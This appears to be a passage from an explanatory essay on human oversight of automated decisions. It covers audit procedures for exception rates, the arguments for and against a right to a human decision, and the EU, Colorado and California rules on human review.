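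The difference is hard to interpret, mainly because the comparison leaves out every session that wasn't flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode. At the reported rates, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto sessions would contain serious harm, so auto mode would have the higher overall rate. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions were flagged in each mode, so either one could have the higher overall rate.

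Besides users choosing their own mode, another selection problem is that the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. The grader was also a model and may have missed some of the same dangers as the automated check. If the grading is roughly right, the 6.3% still shows that manual approval often failed to prevent serious harm in the flagged sessions.

### A diagnostic procedure

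An organisation that sees its exception rate change, or that worries about a rate that never does, could go through these steps:

1. **Split the rate.** Count deferrals and overrides separately for each kind of case.
2. **Apply the old rates to the new mix.** In the insurance example, this gives 12% when more unusual claims arrive, so the mix explains the whole rise. When the system defers more routine claims it gives 8.5%, so the mix explains none of it.
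3. **Look for the cause.** If the mix has changed, check how close the reviewers are to their capacity. If the rate has changed within one kind of case, check the threshold, the model version and how staff record the data. Automated monitoring can help here. The system in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* picked up changes in how often a hospital ran two blood tests.
4. **Check the reviewers' changes.** Establish the right answer for a sample of deferred cases, then count right and wrong changes and compare the net gain with the cost of review.
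5. **Audit cases that the system never deferred.** Choose them at random from all the automatic decisions.

Only the last step can find mistakes that the system made with high confidence and that nobody objected to. An ordinary reviewer should decide each audited case without seeing the system's answer, to avoid automation bias. A senior colleague then independently establishes the right answer. The insurer learns how often the system is wrong and whether a reviewer would have done better.

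With 915 automatic decisions a day, the 2% sample suggested earlier is about 18 audits a day, or 400 a month. If 12 of those 400 decisions are wrong, the error rate is about 3%, with a plausible range of roughly 2% to 5%. That would mean around 600 wrong decisions a month that never showed up as deferrals. To catch more of the rare but very costly errors, the insurer should audit a larger share of large payments and adjust for this when it calculates the overall error rate.

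Together, the last two steps suggest which way to move the boundary:

| Reviewers' changes to deferred cases | Errors in audited automatic decisions | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Worth their cost | Many, and reviewers catch them | Defer more, and repair the model |
| Worth their cost | Few | Leave the boundary where it is |
| Not worth their cost | Few | Defer less |
| Not worth their cost | Many, and reviewers miss them too | Get reviewers better information before moving the boundary |

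Whether to defer more or fewer cases can depend on the kind of case. An insurer might find that it should defer fewer routine claims and more claims from abroad, which could leave its overall deferral rate unchanged.

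## Rules and arguments that reserve decisions for people

Under the tests used so far, human review is worth having only if it improves decisions by more than it costs, but many governments want people involved in some decisions regardless of accuracy. According to *The right to human decision*, political entities governing most of the world's population, including China, the European Union and the United States, have endorsed a right to have a person with final authority review important automated decisions.

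In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) considers four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and exchanging reasons, the quality of the reasoning behind the decision, and harmful side effects. He concludes that none of them supports a general right. He also thinks the dispute is really about when a person gets involved, because people design and run the software anyway.

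The cost of involving people depends heavily on whether they decide every case first or hear appeals from decisions made by software. Taking decisions away from software can also do harm. Huq cites Flint, Michigan, where community pressure in 2018 led the city to give up a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes. The people who took over found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

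### Someone has to answer for the decision

The argument from accountability usually runs like this:

1. When an organisation imposes a serious loss on someone, a person must be answerable for it, which means explaining the decision and facing the consequences if it was wrong.
2. Software can't be answerable in this sense.
3. A person must therefore make the decision.

The premises require only that some person be answerable, so the conclusion doesn't follow. An insurer's head of claims can answer for 850 automatic decisions a day, just as she answers for staff decisions she never sees. She would need to know the system's error rate, be able to find out why it refused a particular claim, and have the power to switch it off.

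The argument supports a human decision in every case only if we also assume that nobody can answer for a decision about an individual without having considered that individual's case. This assumption is plausible for a prison sentence, but much less so for a €60 vet's bill. On sentencing, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held in 2016 that a risk score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, and Huq takes this to rule out full automation.

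Adding a reviewer can weaken accountability. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, questions the assumption that human review is enough to preserve accountability. A reviewer with a minute per case may take the blame for errors she had no real chance of finding, while the managers who set her workload escape it.

### The person affected has to be able to object

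Another argument is that people are entitled to dispute a decision that seriously harms them. To do so effectively, they need to know the grounds for the decision and be able to put their case to someone who can change it. That should be a person, because software that lacks a decisive fact is badly placed to judge whether the fact matters. This is a good argument for letting people appeal to a human, but it doesn't show that a human must make the original decision.

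Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only when one conscientious person investigated. Human review of every application might have prevented the refusal, but a quick appeal to that same person would have corrected it.

An appeals process in effect lets the affected person decide which cases go to a human. Suppose a system refuses 1,000 claims, 60 of them wrongly. If half of the wrongly refused customers appeal, along with 40 of those correctly refused, staff review 70 claims and can correct up to 30 errors. Reviewing all 1,000 in advance could correct up to 60. Appeals can therefore correct up to half of the errors with 7% of the reviews, and customers who appeal may provide information the system lacked.

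The weakness is that appeals don't help the 30 wrongly refused customers who don't file one. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed on Colorado's new rules, argues that people must be able to identify the grounds for a decision and investigate what may be wrong with it. A job applicant may not even know that software removed her from the shortlist. Where people can't realistically appeal, the argument does support having a person decide first.

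### Harm that an appeal can't repair

An appeal is also useless if the harm can't be undone by the time someone hears it. If a vet won't operate on a cat until the insurer agrees to pay, the cat could die from a wrongful refusal before its owner wins an appeal. The argument from irreversibility is that a decision that could cause this kind of harm needs a check before it takes effect.

That something need not be a person. An agency can keep paying a benefit while the claimant disputes its withdrawal, which makes an irreversible decision reversible for a while. An organisation can also make its software more reluctant to take the irreversible step. Suppose the insurer receives 100 urgent requests to approve an operation:

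| Who decides | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful payments | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| System, as first set up | 5 | 1 | 94 |
| Staff | 1 | 9 | 90 |
| System, set to refuse less often | 1 | 7 | 92 |

Staff are less accurate than the original system, but they are the better choice if a wrongful refusal is more than twice as bad as a wrongful payment. The more cautious system is better still, because it makes as few wrongful refusals as staff do and fewer wrongful payments. So irreversibility changes how much each error matters, but staff still have to do better than the best available system to justify reserving the decision for them.

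A software fault can repeat the same irreversible mistake thousands of times before anyone notices, while separate human reviewers are less likely to all make the same mistake at once. Average error rates don't capture this danger. It is a reason to limit how many irreversible actions a system can take before someone checks, even if the system usually makes errors less often than human reviewers do.

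### Whether some decisions belong to people anyway

The arguments above don't rule out a stronger view, that the human decision matters in itself. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which algorithms aren't equipped to handle. They criticise the common claim that human judgment is so flawed that machines would be an improvement.

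The law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued in 2019 that in a democracy, those who judge others should themselves be open to judgment. A machine can never stand trial, so on this view it shouldn't sentence anyone, however accurate it is.

An appeal can't satisfy either argument, because both object to the absence of a person's judgment, which correcting an error doesn't supply. Both arguments are strongest when the decision involves mercy or blame, which a prediction of reoffending doesn't measure. They are weak when the task is to check whether a treatment date falls within an insurance policy's coverage period. They also assume that the person actually exercises judgment, which is doubtful in a bail hearing that lasts less than five minutes.

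Huq rejects only a general right to a human decision, so his conclusion still allows a few kinds of decision to be reserved for people. He thinks machine decisions are feasible where there are many similar cases and enough past data, which excludes many matters that courts now settle by trial. Where machine decisions are feasible, he would usually replace the right to a human decision with a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". This right is meant to address due process, privacy and discrimination as well as the accuracy of confidence scores.

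### Where European law draws the line

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This would normally cover a refused mortgage, but probably not a refused claim for a €60 vet's bill. The boundary depends on the kind of decision and its consequences, not on the software's accuracy.

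The article has wide exceptions. A company may automate such a decision if that is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must afterwards let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee sign off on whatever the software produces. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal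 in almost every loan application.

The judgment sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, but it does mean that a lender can't assume it has deferred a case just because a person made the final decision. The article also doesn't guarantee that the review is any good. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* points out that there is no guidance on judging a review's quality afterwards, so a company could comply by setting up a review department whose staff have little power.

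Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Organisations using these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

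Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to decide each case. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for police and border work.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers fields such as hiring, lending, housing and insurance. It applies when software "materially influences" a decision. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) explains that the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people.

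The department, headed by the state's Attorney General, proposed two versions of this test in August. Under the first, an output counted unless its effect was trivial. An organisation could show independence by proving that the decision-maker had recorded her own judgment before seeing the output. Under the second, an output counted only if it was a substantial factor in the decision. To show independence, the organisation could point to a review of other substantial information by someone with the authority and knowledge to decide.

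The Attorney General adopted rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the central provision, which presumes that a score or ranking influenced a hiring decision if the employer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". In the rules' example, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because she saw the scores, but she can probably rebut it if she has evidence of her own review. She can't if she just hired the top name on the list.

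The list of acceptable evidence closely resembles the second August proposal but adds that the reviewer had the time reasonably necessary for the review. It also includes evidence that the employer made a decision inconsistent with the output. Employers should be careful about relying on such decisions, because overriding a recommendation doesn't show good judgment. Most of the bail judges described earlier made results worse when they overrode recommendations.

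The presumption settles only whether the Act covers the decision, not whether the employer did anything wrong. If the Act covers a rejection, the employer must explain the software's role within 30 days. A candidate who asks for human review should get confirmation within 10 days and a result within 45, and AI may not assist in the review. Colorado therefore lets software decide first and gives the person an appeal, but under the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), organisations owe this review only to the extent that it is commercially reasonable.

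The rules also give employers and insurers a legal reason to hide the system's provisional answer from reviewers, because a reviewer who never sees it is much less likely to trigger the presumption. The experiments described earlier don't settle whether hiding the answer makes reviewers more accurate.

California's rules start on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they apply only if software substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. In Colorado, by contrast, the presumption starts when a reviewer looks at the score. Companies that California's rules cover must generally offer either an opt-out or a human appeal.

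Colorado's approach is still untested. Enforcement is on hold until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the October draft went beyond the statute and that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs.

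### When reviewers can't do the job

All these laws assume that a reviewer can spot a bad decision. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and found this assumption mostly unexamined. His first objection is that people can't perform the oversight the policies ask of them, which fits much of the experimental evidence. His second is that the policies make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing to the official who checks it, which shifts the blame to that official.

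AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a planned Nevada tool that would read the transcript and evidence from an unemployment benefit hearing and recommend a ruling. The aim was to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee who agreed would sign the decision, while one who disagreed would have to revise it, and the agency would investigate the discrepancy. Five minutes is hardly enough to read a hearing transcript, and agreeing would be far less trouble than disagreeing.

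Supporters of oversight can reply that Green's evidence counts against bad review, and that the law can require better review. Signing off after five minutes would be hard to defend under Colorado's tests of time and independent analysis. Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) reports that the August draft also called for reviewers to be trained, able to change the outcome and, where feasible, independent. These requirements address real causes of failure, since reviewers do better when they have information of their own and enough time to use it.

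But the duties concern the conditions of review, not its results. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment had expertise and the final say, yet the AI's predictions didn't make them more accurate on average. An employer could keep perfect records of a review that catches no errors. Green would instead require agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit that evidence to public scrutiny. The two approaches complement each other, because time, authority and information help reviewers catch errors, and a test with known errors shows whether they do. If reviewers fail the test, the agency should repair or withdraw the system, because their approval doesn't protect the people it affects.

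### The price of deferring anyway

The comparative rule can include a reason for human decisions that doesn't depend on accuracy. Let r be the value of having a person decide, measured in right decisions. The system should then defer when

q − p + r > c.

As before, q and p are the reviewer's and the model's chances of being right, and c is the cost of a review. In group A of the earlier insurance example, the model was right on 98% of 800 claims and staff on 95%. With c at 0.05, deferral is justified only if r is above p − q + c, which is 0.08. If staff decided every claim in the group, they would make 24 more wrong decisions a day than the model, and the reviews would cost as much as another 40 wrong decisions. If the model decided the claims and 2% of customers appealed, staff would review 16 claims a day.

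For routine claims, then, r is close to zero as long as there is a working appeal and a manager who answers for the system. When a decision is serious and the person affected has no realistic way to challenge it in time, accountability and contestability can justify deferral even if it somewhat reduces accuracy. Irreversibility justifies accepting more harmless errors to avoid a few disastrous ones, unless a delay or a more cautious system would achieve the same thing with fewer drawbacks.

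The case for a large r is clearest in decisions such as criminal sentencing, where a person has to judge what someone deserves. Even there, a less accurate judge may detain more people who would have done no harm, or release more who go on to hurt someone. A legislature that reserves the decision for people should estimate and publish those numbers, since the people harmed are often the ones the rule is meant to protect.
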